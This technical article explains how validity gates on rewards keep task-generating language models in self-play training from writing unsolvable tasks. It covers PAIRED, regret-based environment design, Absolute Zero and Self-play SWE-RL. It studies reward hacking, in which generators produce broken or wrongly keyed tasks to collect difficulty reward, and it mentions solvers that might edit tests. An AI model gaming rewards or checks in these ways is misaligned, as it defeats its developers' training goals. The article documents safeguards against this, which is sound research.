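# Validity-gated rewards for training task generators: keeping tasks solvable while rewarding difficulty

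## Why paying for difficulty produces unsolvable tasks

A task generator is a language model that learns to write problems for another language model, the solver, to practice on. The two improve in a loop. The generator writes a batch of tasks, such as math questions, programming puzzles, search queries or bugs planted in working software. The solver attempts each task several times, and a checker marks every attempt right or wrong. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, then updates both models. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes several published systems in this common form, with each system supplying its own rewards for the two roles. Papers also call the generator a proposer, challenger, questioner or setter, and in some systems a single model plays both roles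 under different prompts.

Developers train generators because fixed task sets become too easy. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, argue that building large, high-quality sets by hand may soon become unsustainable as models improve, and *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the same reason for moving beyond a fixed collection of human-written problems. Asking an untrained model for more tasks yields few useful ones. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, counted a task as useful if the solver solved it in one to three of eight attempts. Only 10.1% of their untrained generator's coding puzzles met that standard for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and 5.3% for one with 7 billion.

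A generator that never changes also limits how much the solver can improve. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, tested this with a model that answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. When they froze the generator, the solver's success rate on generated questions rose to about 0.9 and levelled off, while its scores on two outside question sets rose and then fell. Training the solver alone raised its average over seven benchmarks from 41.5 to 44.2, compared with 49.5 when they trained the generator too. In mathematics, *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) likewise found that a frozen generator's questions stop getting harder and the solver soon has little left to learn from them.

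### The highest reward goes to tasks nobody can solve

The solve rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by the solver succeeds. The simplest reward for difficulty is 1 − p. A task that the solver gets right 80% of the time receives 0.2, and one that it gets right 25% of the time receives 0.75. The maximum reward, 1, goes to a task with p = 0, and the easiest way to write such a task is to write a broken one. Lu and colleagues observe that a generator can "hack" the game this way by producing incorrect questions forever. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical flaw of the plain two-player setup.

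The incentive to generate contradictory tasks grows as the solver learns. The solver's success rate p rises on hard but sound tasks, which reduces their reward, while contradictory tasks keep their full reward.

Tasks break in several ways. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, list ambiguous definitions, missing conditions and contradictory assumptions, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds malformed output. In Lu and colleagues' example of a missing condition, a generator reads five biographies and asks who is the earliest-born individual. The question has a correct answer among those five people, but even a solver with access to all of Wikipedia can't know which five people it refers to. A wrong answer key also increases the generator's reward, because the checker marks the solver's correct answer wrong.

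Invalid tasks also make the solver's training less effective. Li and colleagues took 1,273 generated math questions, of which 507 were invalid, and used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to repair the invalid ones while changing their difficulty as little as possible. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately on the original and repaired sets. It averaged 46.17 on seven math benchmarks before training, 46.54 after training on the original set, and 49.91 after training on the repaired set, so the invalid questions eliminated nearly all of the benefit.

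Rewarding tasks of middling difficulty the most does not solve this problem if nothing checks the tasks themselves. R-Zero, a generator–solver system from 2025, uses a reward of 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2| minus a penalty for repetition, where p̂ is an estimate of the solve rate. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This means p̂ measures agreement among the solver's attempts, and an ambiguous question that splits those attempts can look ideally difficult. Li and colleagues sampled 200 R-Zero questions from each of five training rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge them. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%.

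### The gated reward

A validity gate withholds the difficulty reward until a task meets some condition. The general form, which covers most of the systems that matter here, is

R = V · 1[p̂ > 0] · (1 − p̂)

V is the verifier gate, which equals 1 if a separate check accepts the task and its reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The middle factor is the success gate, which equals 1 if at least one of the K attempts succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the difficulty reward, where p̂ is now the share of the K attempts that succeeded. Because the factors are multiplied, the reward is 0 if either gate is 0. With the success gate, the highest reward goes to a task that the solver gets right exactly once in K attempts, so the choice of K affects how hard that task is.

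Zhao and colleagues use both gates. Their generator writes small programs with inputs, and Python runs them to confirm that they work and to produce the answer key. The reward is 1 − p̂, or zero if the solver never succeeds. Lai and colleagues drop the middle factor and use only V. Lu and colleagues also use only V, and they check each question by having the model answer it without searching, from the pages the generator found while writing it. To defeat tricks like the five biographies, they mix four unrelated documents into those pages.

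Methods also differ in how they treat tasks that fail the validity gate. Lai and colleagues give a rejected task zero reward. Lu and colleagues discard it and draw another, so it has no effect on the generator. Zhao and colleagues treat a proposal that yields no valid task as a formatting error, which carries a one-point penalty.

Lu and colleagues also ran their system without the check. Average accuracy fell from 60.0 to 49.5 on general question sets and from 41.6 to 36.7 on questions that need several steps of search. This is good evidence that the check helps, but it doesn't show how, because the check keeps bad questions out of both the solver's training and the generator's reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates these two effects.

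### Three reasons for zero success

When every attempt at a task fails, the task may be impossible, its reference answer or tests may be wrong and reject correct attempts, or it may be sound but too hard for this solver. A generator should get no reward for impossible or wrongly marked tasks, but it arguably should get some for a sound task that is too hard today. A success gate gives zero in all three cases because it uses only p̂, which is 0 in each.

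The best-documented evidence of how often failure points to a faulty task comes from tasks that people wrote. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues, each reviewed by three experts before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions, so a correct fix crashes on import. The engineers reported no such fault in the rest, which were presumably just hard. The failures alone don't distinguish the two groups, and telling them apart took at least six engineers per task.

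A single success is decent evidence that a task is solvable as written, but it isn't proof, so a success gate can still let through flawed tasks. The audit found that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning drew on its memory of the software's release notes. A model could also pass such a task with a lucky guess.

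Whether a task counts as too hard depends on the model attempting it. *X-Coder* (2026) ran several strong models once on each task in a set of generated programming problems. DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed fewer than a fifth of the test cases on 13.12% of the tasks, compared with 3.07% for GPT-5-High. GPT-5-High therefore passed at least a fifth of the test cases on most of the tasks where R1-0528 did not. The paper treats the remaining 3.07% as probably ambiguous, underspecified, unsolvable or wrongly tested.

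Some valid tasks have a zero success rate. Lai and colleagues could count them because they worked on indefinite integrals, where software can check whether a solution exists by differentiating the reference answer and comparing the result with the question. Valid problems that the solver missed in all ten attempts made up 4.6%, 7.0% and 8.7% of the generated pools in three successive iterations. A success gate would have given them no reward.

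The share can be far larger. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write planning problems, each with a story and a mathematical formulation of it. Standard optimization software confirmed that every formulation had a best solution. The solver, which saw only the story, failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of these problems, succeeded one to six times on 32.3%, and succeeded seven or eight times on 12.0%. The generator's reward depended on the problem's validity and structure, not on solver failure. Because the software checks only the formulation, a problem could pass even if its story left out a constraint that the solver needed. It is unknown how many of the 55.7% were difficult and how many had faulty stories.

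### From reward to update

Most of these systems train the generator with a group-relative update, usually GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and outputs with negative scores less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A solver with all-or-nothing rewards therefore learns nothing from a task it always fails. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by giving partial credit, so failed attempts can receive different rewards. For a generator, the group is a set of candidate tasks. A task that fails the gate gets zero reward, so its score is negative if any other task in the group gets a positive reward. The gate therefore discourages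 broken tasks even without an explicit penalty.

Many systems add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It compares how probable the trained model's outputs are under each model, averaging the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. Training subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, so a larger β keeps the generator closer to the reference model. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.05 for coding puzzles and 0.1 for math. The penalty doesn't take into account whether a task has a solution, so its effect on broken tasks depends on how many of them the reference model already wrote and on whether there is a validity gate.

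### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a reference generator's tasks are unsolvable (p = 0), 30% are easy (p = 0.8), and 10% are hard but solvable (p = 0.25). These numbers are invented but plausible. In the integration experiment of Lai and colleagues, only 30.6% of the generator's output had a correct reference answer before reinforcement learning, and Wolf and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of an untrained generator's output was at a useful difficulty.

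If the solve rates are known exactly and a verifier rejects every unsolvable task and accepts the rest, a success gate and a verifier gate give the same rewards. The last two columns subtract the average reward over everything the generator writes, which is roughly what a group-relative update does with large groups.

| Kind of task | Share | p | Reward without gate | Reward with gate | Minus average, without gate | Minus average, with gate |
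|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 60% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.265 | −0.135 |
| Easy | 30% | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.535 | +0.065 |
| Hard, solvable | 10% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.015 | +0.615 |
| Average | | | 0.735 | 0.135 | | |

Without the gate, unsolvable tasks receive about 82% of all the reward. Hard, solvable tasks start only slightly above the average reward. Once the unsolvable share has grown a little, the average passes 0.75 and training begins to make the hard, solvable tasks less likely too. With the gate, hard, solvable tasks receive far more reward than any others. Easy tasks also start slightly above average because so much of the output receives no reward, but they fall below it when the average reaches 0.2.

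## PAIRED: rewarding environments that one solver completes and another fails

Researchers were looking for ways to keep generated tasks solvable before language models were used to write the tasks. Between 2017 and 2024, they worked mostly with agents that learn to cross mazes, control simulated robots or fill in mock web pages. The generator in these systems builds an environment instead of writing a question. The simplest unsolvable task is a maze whose goal is walled off.

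### Earlier ways to keep tasks solvable

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) had the generator perform each task before setting it. The generator, Alice, controls an agent for a while and then stops. The solver, Bob, takes over and must either start where Alice started and reach the state she reached, or return the environment to its original state. Bob can always repeat Alice's task in principle, because she has just done it, but he can undo it only where actions are reversible. The method therefore needs an environment that is nearly reversible or can be reset.

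Alice's reward is γ · max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take and γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. In the maze experiments, an episode lasted at most 80 steps and γ was 0.1. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice receives 6. If she takes 30 steps and Bob fails, she receives 2, and from 40 steps onward she receives nothing. Her best choice is therefore the quickest task that Bob can't do. In one training run, Alice's tasks involved one object at first, then two, then three.

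The reward favours the single hardest task for Bob and gives no credit for variety. When the agent was a simulated swimming worm, Alice ended up mostly teaching Bob to move in one direction. This is an early example of diversity collapse, in which a generator narrows to a few kinds of task even though the tasks remain solvable.

Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, gave the generator a separate objective for each property they wanted in a goal:

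- Validity: some possible solver has a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. The current solver's ability doesn't matter.
- Feasibility: the probability that the current solver reaches the goal, which is the solve rate p. A separate network, the judge, learns to predict it. The generator receives a target between 0 and 1 and pays a penalty for goals whose predicted solve rate misses it.
- Coverage: the variety of the goals, measured by entropy.

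The validity objective makes the generator more likely to propose goals that the solver has already reached, including ones it reached by accident while attempting something else. This is indirect evidence of validity, and it doesn't support valid goals that the solver has never reached. The validity objective is also added to the other objectives instead of multiplying them as a gate would, so an unreachable goal can still gain from the coverage term.

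Simpler tasks didn't need all three objectives, but in a simulated 3D room where the agent had to bring two given colours side by side into view, removing any one of them made the solver substantially worse. With coverage alone, most of the proposed goals were impossible, at least for the solver at that stage. Without coverage, the goals were less varied early in training, and their variety collapsed further later.

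### How PAIRED works

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, divided Alice's job between two models. One builds the environment and the other shows that it can be solved. They called the method PAIRED, for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. Each round has five steps:

1. The generator builds an environment. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks on a 13 × 13 grid.
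2. The protagonist, which is the solver the developers want to train, attempts the maze several times.
3. The antagonist, a second solver that is also learning, attempts the same maze several times.
4. The generator receives the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. A return is the total reward from one attempt.
5. All three models update by reinforcement learning. The generator is trained to increase the difference. The two solvers train either on the same difference, with opposite signs, or on the ordinary reward for reaching the goal.

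The difference estimates regret, the decision-theory term for the gap between a decision's result and the best result available. Measuring the protagonist's regret exactly would require a perfect solver, so PAIRED uses the antagonist instead.

A minimax generator, the main alternative at the time, has no antagonist. Its reward is the negative of the protagonist's average return, so the generator is rewarded for difficulty whether or not the environment is solvable.

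The following mazes are invented, but they use the scoring rule from the experiments. An agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and an agent that fails to reach it receives 0. The step limit here is 250.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | PAIRED reward | Minimax reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room; both reach the goal in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0 | −0.964 |
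| Short detour of 25 steps; protagonist succeeds half the time | 0.910 | 0.455 | 0.455 | −0.455 |
| Short detour of 25 steps; protagonist always fails | 0.910 | 0 | 0.910 | 0 |
| Long route of 150 steps; protagonist always fails | 0.460 | 0 | 0.460 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum minimax reward here is 0, and the walled-off maze receives it, as do both mazes that the protagonist always fails. The minimax reward therefore does not favor solvable mazes over impossible ones. PAIRED also gives the walled-off maze 0, because the antagonist fails it too, but gives its highest reward to the short detour, because the antagonist scores more on a quick route. The generator therefore earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the reward disappears and the generator has to find a harder one.

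PAIRED's reward acts as a soft validity gate. PAIRED doesn't check whether a path to the goal exists, so a solvable maze that defeats both solvers gets 0, just like an impossible one. If the protagonist outperforms the antagonist, the reward is negative, and a solvable maze gets less than an impossible one. In their best maze runs, Dennis and colleagues replaced negative rewards with 0, so that both mazes get the same reward.

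### Results in mazes and robot control

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimax generator, a version of minimax with populations of generators and solvers, and random placement of the agent, goal and walls. They trained each method five times. Solvable routes kept getting longer only in PAIRED's mazes, and its protagonist learned to solve more complex mazes than solvers trained by the other methods. Solvers trained by either minimax method did about as well as those trained on random mazes.

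The trained solvers were then tested on mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each solver. In a layout called Labyrinth, PAIRED solvers reached the goal in 40% of attempts, minimax solvers in 10%, and solvers trained on random mazes in none. In another, called Maze, PAIRED solvers succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two groups in none. The gap was much smaller on easier layouts. PAIRED clearly did better than the alternatives on the hard mazes, but its solvers still failed most of their attempts there.

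A second experiment used a simulated hopping robot. The generator applied extra forces to the robot's joints, and the researchers raised its maximum strength over the first 300 training rounds until it equalled the robot's own. After that, the minimax generator kept the robot's reward at zero until training ended. The PAIRED generator kept the task feasible, and the robot trained with it performed better when the researchers later varied mass and friction.

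PAIRED did badly when too few of the early mazes were solvable. In an alternative design, the generator went through the grid tile by tile, choosing a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing for each. The shortest route through the mazes that solvers completed averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the usual design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator working this way produces mostly impossible mazes. Both solvers would then fail on almost every maze, so almost every reward would be 0 and the generator couldn't learn which changes would help.

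### Web pages and the missing signal

The same problem appeared on web pages. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to assemble mock websites from 40 kinds of element, such as text boxes, menus and product lists. The solver received instructions, such as a flight's date and destination, and had to fill in the right fields. The original PAIRED failed to learn. Early in training, the protagonist and antagonist scored nearly the same, so the difference between their scores carried little information.

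The first change let either solver be the antagonist. If the two returns are R_A and R_P, the generator receives max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P), which is positive whenever the returns differ. The second change added a budget term that pushes the generator to use fewer elements while the better solver is struggling and more once it succeeds. With both changes, the solver completed more than 80% of attempts on the easiest versions of some unseen tasks.

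Dennis and colleagues had tried a similar flexible antagonist in mazes and found it did worse than a fixed one. They thought the generator could learn to coordinate with a fixed antagonist but not with a changing one. On the web pages, a fixed antagonist rarely had a useful lead, which may explain why a flexible one helped there.

A follow-up system, CoDE, kept both ideas in revised form. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) tested it on five kinds of unseen web task, including logging in, booking a flight and shopping. CoDE's solver completed 92% to 98% of them and PAIRED's completed 6% to 20%. In mazes with keys, doors and boxes, CoDE's solver completed 45% and PAIRED's 16%. CoDE's success rates were lower when it used page elements scraped from 200 real websites, ranging from 9% to 63% depending on the task and its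 difficulty. The two web studies compared PAIRED with improved versions of itself, random pages and other curricula, but not with a minimax generator, so the direct evidence against minimax comes from the mazes and the robot.

CoDE's difficulty term rewards the generator in proportion to the number of elements it placed if the best solver does well, and penalizes it in the same proportion if every solver does badly. When every solver fails, this penalty pushes the generator towards simpler pages, whereas plain regret would be 0. The term requires a measure of difficulty that developers can read directly from the task. Counting form fields is reasonable for a website, but a longer math question isn't necessarily harder.

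Gur and colleagues also identified a case where regret stops producing a gradual curriculum. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores 0, there is no bonus for speed, and every environment is solvable. A perfect antagonist always scores 1, so the generator's reward is the plain difficulty reward, 1 − p, where p is the protagonist's success rate. The generator can maximize it by adding steps until the protagonist has almost no chance of finishing. PAIRED favors the easiest failed task only when there is a bonus for speed, and most tasks for language models are marked only right or wrong.

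### A guarantee that needs a good antagonist

Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED's protagonist achieves the smallest possible worst-case regret under two conditions. The three models must reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and the generator and antagonist must be playing the best joint response to the protagonist. The generator and antagonist then count as one player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, so standard results for two-player zero-sum games apply. If some solver could succeed in every environment where success is possible, and successes score well above failures, the protagonist will also succeed in all of those environments.

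Without the joint condition, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, because otherwise the protagonist could improve by copying the antagonist. This guarantee means little if the antagonist is weak, and training may never reach an equilibrium.

Training can go wrong even with a capable antagonist, as happened in a simulated car-racing task. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the tracks became much simpler after about 2 million training steps. After 5 million, the protagonist still couldn't drive plain round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both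 had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. The generator kept receiving reward for solvable tracks that taught the protagonist nothing.

Jiang and colleagues responded by reusing good environments. They started from Prioritized Level Replay, which generates environments at random, stores the ones where the solver seems to have most to learn, and returns to them during training. They scored environments by estimated regret and stopped training the solver on new ones, so it learned from an environment only when that environment was replayed. In the terms used for task generators, this is a data gate, because it controls what the solver trains on.

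Training only on replayed environments gives the solver less data but strengthens the guarantee. If a fraction q of the training comes from regret-maximizing replay and the rest from random environments, the solver's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the best achievable by up to 2(1 − q) times the range of possible returns, a gap that disappears when q is 1. In the same paper, combining replay with PAIRED's learned generator restored some of the complexity of the race tracks. Solvers trained with either replay method handled unfamiliar mazes and tracks better than their counterparts trained without the new replay scheme.

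By 2023 the leading methods selected or edited random environments, and Mediratta and colleagues tried to make the learned generator competitive again. They found that it often converged on a few designs, so they added an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. To help a protagonist that had fallen behind, they trained it to imitate the antagonist, which could already solve the tracks. They also tried replacing the learned generator with random edits, scored by the gap between the two solvers. With such changes PAIRED matched or exceeded the leading methods in several environments, including mazes and car racing.

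### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Better training doesn't help if the generator maximizes the wrong quantity. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the solver. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it scores 1 and choosing the wrong side scores −1. The solver can only guess, so it averages 0, while a solver that knew where the goal was would score 1. The regret is the difference between these scores, which is 1, and practice can't lower it. Ordinary mazes in the same example score at most 0.9, so their regret is at most 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped mazes, even if the solver still has plenty to learn from the others.

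The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages. Once the generator and solver have settled, it freezes the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments chosen so far. It then removes those environments from the generator's options and repeats the process with the rest. Each stage preserves the original worst-case guarantee, and the worst-case regret among the remaining environments cannot rise. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, ReMiDi kept improving the solver after standard methods had stalled.

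The usual estimates of regret can have a similar fault. One that Jiang and colleagues use is the highest return the solver has ever achieved in an environment minus the return it is predicted to get now. On a pass-or-fail task, the highest return is 1 after a single success and an accurate prediction is the solver's pass rate p, so the estimate is 1 − p. This is the solver's failure rate, which doesn't show whether practice would help. A task the solver once passed by a lucky guess can keep a high score indefinitely.

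PAIRED's reward also reduces to the difficulty reward behind a success gate if a single solver acts as both protagonist and antagonist. On a pass-or-fail task, the best of K attempts is 1 if any of them succeeded and 0 otherwise. The best minus the average is therefore 1[p̂ > 0] − p̂, which equals 1[p̂ > 0] · (1 − p̂). Later systems for language models use similar gates. Self-play SWE-RL, for example, requires at least one success in eight attempts. Dropping the antagonist removes the need to train a second solver and avoids the problem of one solver falling behind the other. But a single solver can't show that a task it always fails is solvable, which a separate antagonist could do by solving it.

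## Self-play SWE-RL: requiring at least one success in eight attempts

Self-play SWE-RL applies a single-solver gate to software bugs. Researchers at Meta, the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon University released it in December 2025. One language model with 32 billion parameters plants a bug in a working code repository under one prompt and repairs it under another. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, wanted to train software agents without the issue descriptions and tests that people usually prepare for them.

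The generator starts with a repository and its installed dependencies. Nobody tells it how to run the tests, or whether there are any, so it has to explore. It then submits five files:

- a patch that puts the bug into the code
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files involved
- a parser that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests which would expose the bug

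The second patch also serves as the task description. The solver receives the damaged repository and the reverse of this patch, which shows the tests its repair has to pass. The system erases the repository's version history first, so the solver can't look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before grading, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The solver's reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

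A failed repair leaves the code broken in a new way, and the system turns that state into another task, called a higher-order bug. It stops after one round because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

### The consistency checks

Seven checks decide whether a bug reaches the solver. Together they form a verifier gate:

1. Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list covers every file that the weakening patch touches.
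2. The parser reliably converts raw test output into results for individual tests.
3. On the original code, the script produces a required number of passing tests.
4. The bug patch changes at least a minimum number of code files.
5. At least a minimum number of tests that passed on the original code fail on the buggy code.
6. Some of those failing tests pass once the weakening patch is in place.
7. For each changed file, restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass. This shows that every changed file contributes to the bug.

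Because the tests pass on the original code, every bug that gets through the checks has at least one known repair, which is to restore the original code. An unsolvable task can get through only if the tests behave erratically. The checks don't show whether the solver has a realistic chance of finding a repair, and the reward deals with that separately.

### The reward and its relatives

The solver attempts each consistent bug eight times to estimate p̂. The generator's reward is

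- −1 if a consistency check fails
- −α if p̂ is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)p̂ otherwise

with α = 0.8. A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts earns 0.775, the maximum. One that it repairs four times earns 0.1, and from five repairs upward the reward is negative.

Wei and colleagues adapted this reward from the one Zhao and colleagues used in Absolute Zero, which is 1 − p̂ for a valid task, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. For valid tasks, multiplying the Absolute Zero reward by 1 + α and subtracting α gives the Self-play SWE-RL reward exactly, so α doesn't change how valid bugs rank. It sets the distance between the rewards for a consistent bug that the solver never repaired and an inconsistent bug, which is 0.2 here and 1 in Absolute Zero.

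Two other systems use gates of the same kind. *MORE* (Shi, Fu et al., 2026) trains a model to choose how much reasoning a problem needs, on tasks the model generates as in Absolute Zero. The task part of the generator's reward is 1[p̂ > 0](1 − p̂) for a valid task, again with eight attempts, and 0 for an invalid one. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian et al., 2026) trains models to call software tools, such as a flight search. Its generator writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call, and receives the full difficulty reward if the solver matches that call in 25% to 75% of eight attempts. Outside that band the reward falls off smoothly, except that it drops to 0 if no attempt matches.

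| System | Check fails | Never solved | Solved 1 in 8 | Solved 4 in 8 | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) | −1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues) | −1 | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| MORE (Shi and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tool-R0 (Acikgoz and colleagues), difficulty part only | scored separately | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.11 |

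In MORE, a sound task that is too hard earns the same as a broken one, so the reward doesn't train the generator to favor the sound task. Without its gate, Tool-R0 would give an unsolved task a difficulty reward of only 0.11, because the smooth fall-off already makes the reward low that far from the band. Tool-R0 also adds the difficulty reward to separate points for format and validity, which an unsolved task keeps.

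An unsolved task can still be useful to the solver. Absolute Zero and MORE add every valid task to the solver's training pool, whether or not the generator was rewarded for it. In these systems, the success gate affects only what the generator learns to write.

### The number of attempts sets the difficulty

If the reward were based on each bug's true solve rate, p, the generator would maximize it by making p as small as possible without reaching zero. But eight failed attempts can't distinguish a bug with p = 0 from one with p = 0.01, so the generator has to aim for a higher p. The reward determines how much higher.

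Suppose the solver makes K independent attempts.

1. On average p̂ equals p. If the formula 1 − (1 + α)p̂ applied everywhere, the expected reward would be 1 − (1 + α)p.
2. The formula already gives the right value, −α, when every attempt succeeds. When every attempt fails, it gives 1 and the true reward is −α, so it is too high by 1 + α.
3. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Subtracting the error in proportion gives the true expected reward:

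E[R] = 1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)^K

A harder bug earns more when the solver repairs it at least once, but it is also more likely to go unrepaired. The two effects balance when K(1 − p)^(K−1) = 1, so the most profitable solve rate is

p* = 1 − K^(−1/(K−1))

The factor 1 + α multiplies both effects, so it doesn't change where the expected reward peaks. The reward 1[p̂ > 0](1 − p̂) has expected value 1 − p − (1 − p)^K, which peaks at the same p.

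For K = 8, the best target success rate is p = 0.26. Wei and colleagues plotted the curve and put the peak "around 0.2". The difference hardly matters because the curve is flat near the peak. With α = 0.8, the expected reward is 0.34 at p = 0.2, 0.37 at the peak and 0.31 at p = 0.35.

| Attempts (K) | Best target (p*) | Chance that a valid task with p = 0.05 fails the gate | Same, with p = 0.01 |
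|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 81% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 44% | 85% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 4% | 53% |

The choice of K therefore determines how difficult the generator is trained to make its tasks. Wei and colleagues chose groups of eight so that attempts wouldn't take too long, but this also set the target difficulty. The solve rate that earns the highest reward is close to (ln K)/K, so the generator would be trained to aim for a 1% solve rate only if the solver made about 650 attempts at each task. That many attempts would be impractical because each one is a long session of reading and editing code, and 448 of the 512 processors already do nothing but generate such sessions.

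The calculation also assumes that the generator can produce bugs with any chosen solve rate. A real generator will sometimes miss its target, and bugs that are too hard reduce the reward more than bugs that are too easy. With K = 8, a solve rate 0.2 below the best target lowers the expected reward by 0.60, while one 0.2 above it lowers the reward by 0.21. An imprecise generator therefore does better to aim for a solve rate above 0.26. A bug that the solver repairs half the time earns more on average (0.09) than one that it repairs a tenth of the time (0.05).

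### Valid tasks that the gate rejects

The rejections in the table fall on the tasks at the edge of the solver's ability, which a difficulty reward is supposed to encourage.

How many real tasks are affected depends on how solve rates are spread. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), which concerns models that can abstain from questions they are unlikely to answer, reports that on four benchmarks, 19.31% of the questions with no success in eight attempts had one by the sixteenth. Only 0.43% gained their first success between attempts 16 and 24, and none did between 24 and 32. So on those benchmarks, doubling K from 8 to 16 would have corrected most of the mistakes that 32 attempts could reveal. The remaining questions could still include some with solve rates of 1% or less.

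*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a 30-billion-parameter solver make four attempts at each generated bug in a diagnostic set. Its checks, like those of Self-play SWE-RL, required the tests to pass on the clean code and fail on the buggy code, so restoring the clean code would always solve the task. Out of 63 groups of four attempts, the solver failed every attempt in 47, succeeded in every attempt in 3 and had mixed results in 13. A gate requiring at least one success in the four attempts would have rejected about three quarters of these valid bugs.

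A stronger model then tried the 47 bugs that the solver had failed to fix, also with four attempts each. It fixed 17 at least once and 9 at least twice. The solver then trained on these repairs for 12 steps. Of five bugs it had always failed before, it now fixed three in some attempts but not others. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the solver could learn to fix some of the rejected bugs.

Liang and colleagues built this second model into the generator's reward. A valid bug now earns a reward if the solver never repairs it but the teacher does at least half the time, or if the solver sometimes repairs it and the teacher does so more often. The teacher has the same role as the antagonist in PAIRED. It doesn't have to be better than the solver overall. A 9-billion-parameter teacher that solved slightly fewer benchmark tasks than the solver also helped, presumably because it succeeded on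 different ones.

After two rounds of training, this system scored 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public software problems. A version that used the teacher's demonstrations but kept the original Self-play SWE-RL generator reward scored 29.9%. The new system also changed how the solver's tasks were selected, so the 1.8-point gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

### Other reward shapes

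A success gate can be combined with rewards other than 1 − p̂. One alternative is p̂(1 − p̂), which is 0 when all or none of the solver's attempts succeed, so it includes the gate. Its expected value is (1 − 1/K)p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 for any K of two or more. Another is to reward a task only if exactly one of the K attempts succeeds. The probability of that is Kp(1 − p)^(K−1), which peaks at p = 1/K.

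| Reward | Best target with K = 8 | Chance that all eight attempts fail at that target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p̂, no gate | 0 | 100% |
| 1 for exactly one success, otherwise 0 | 0.125 | 34% |
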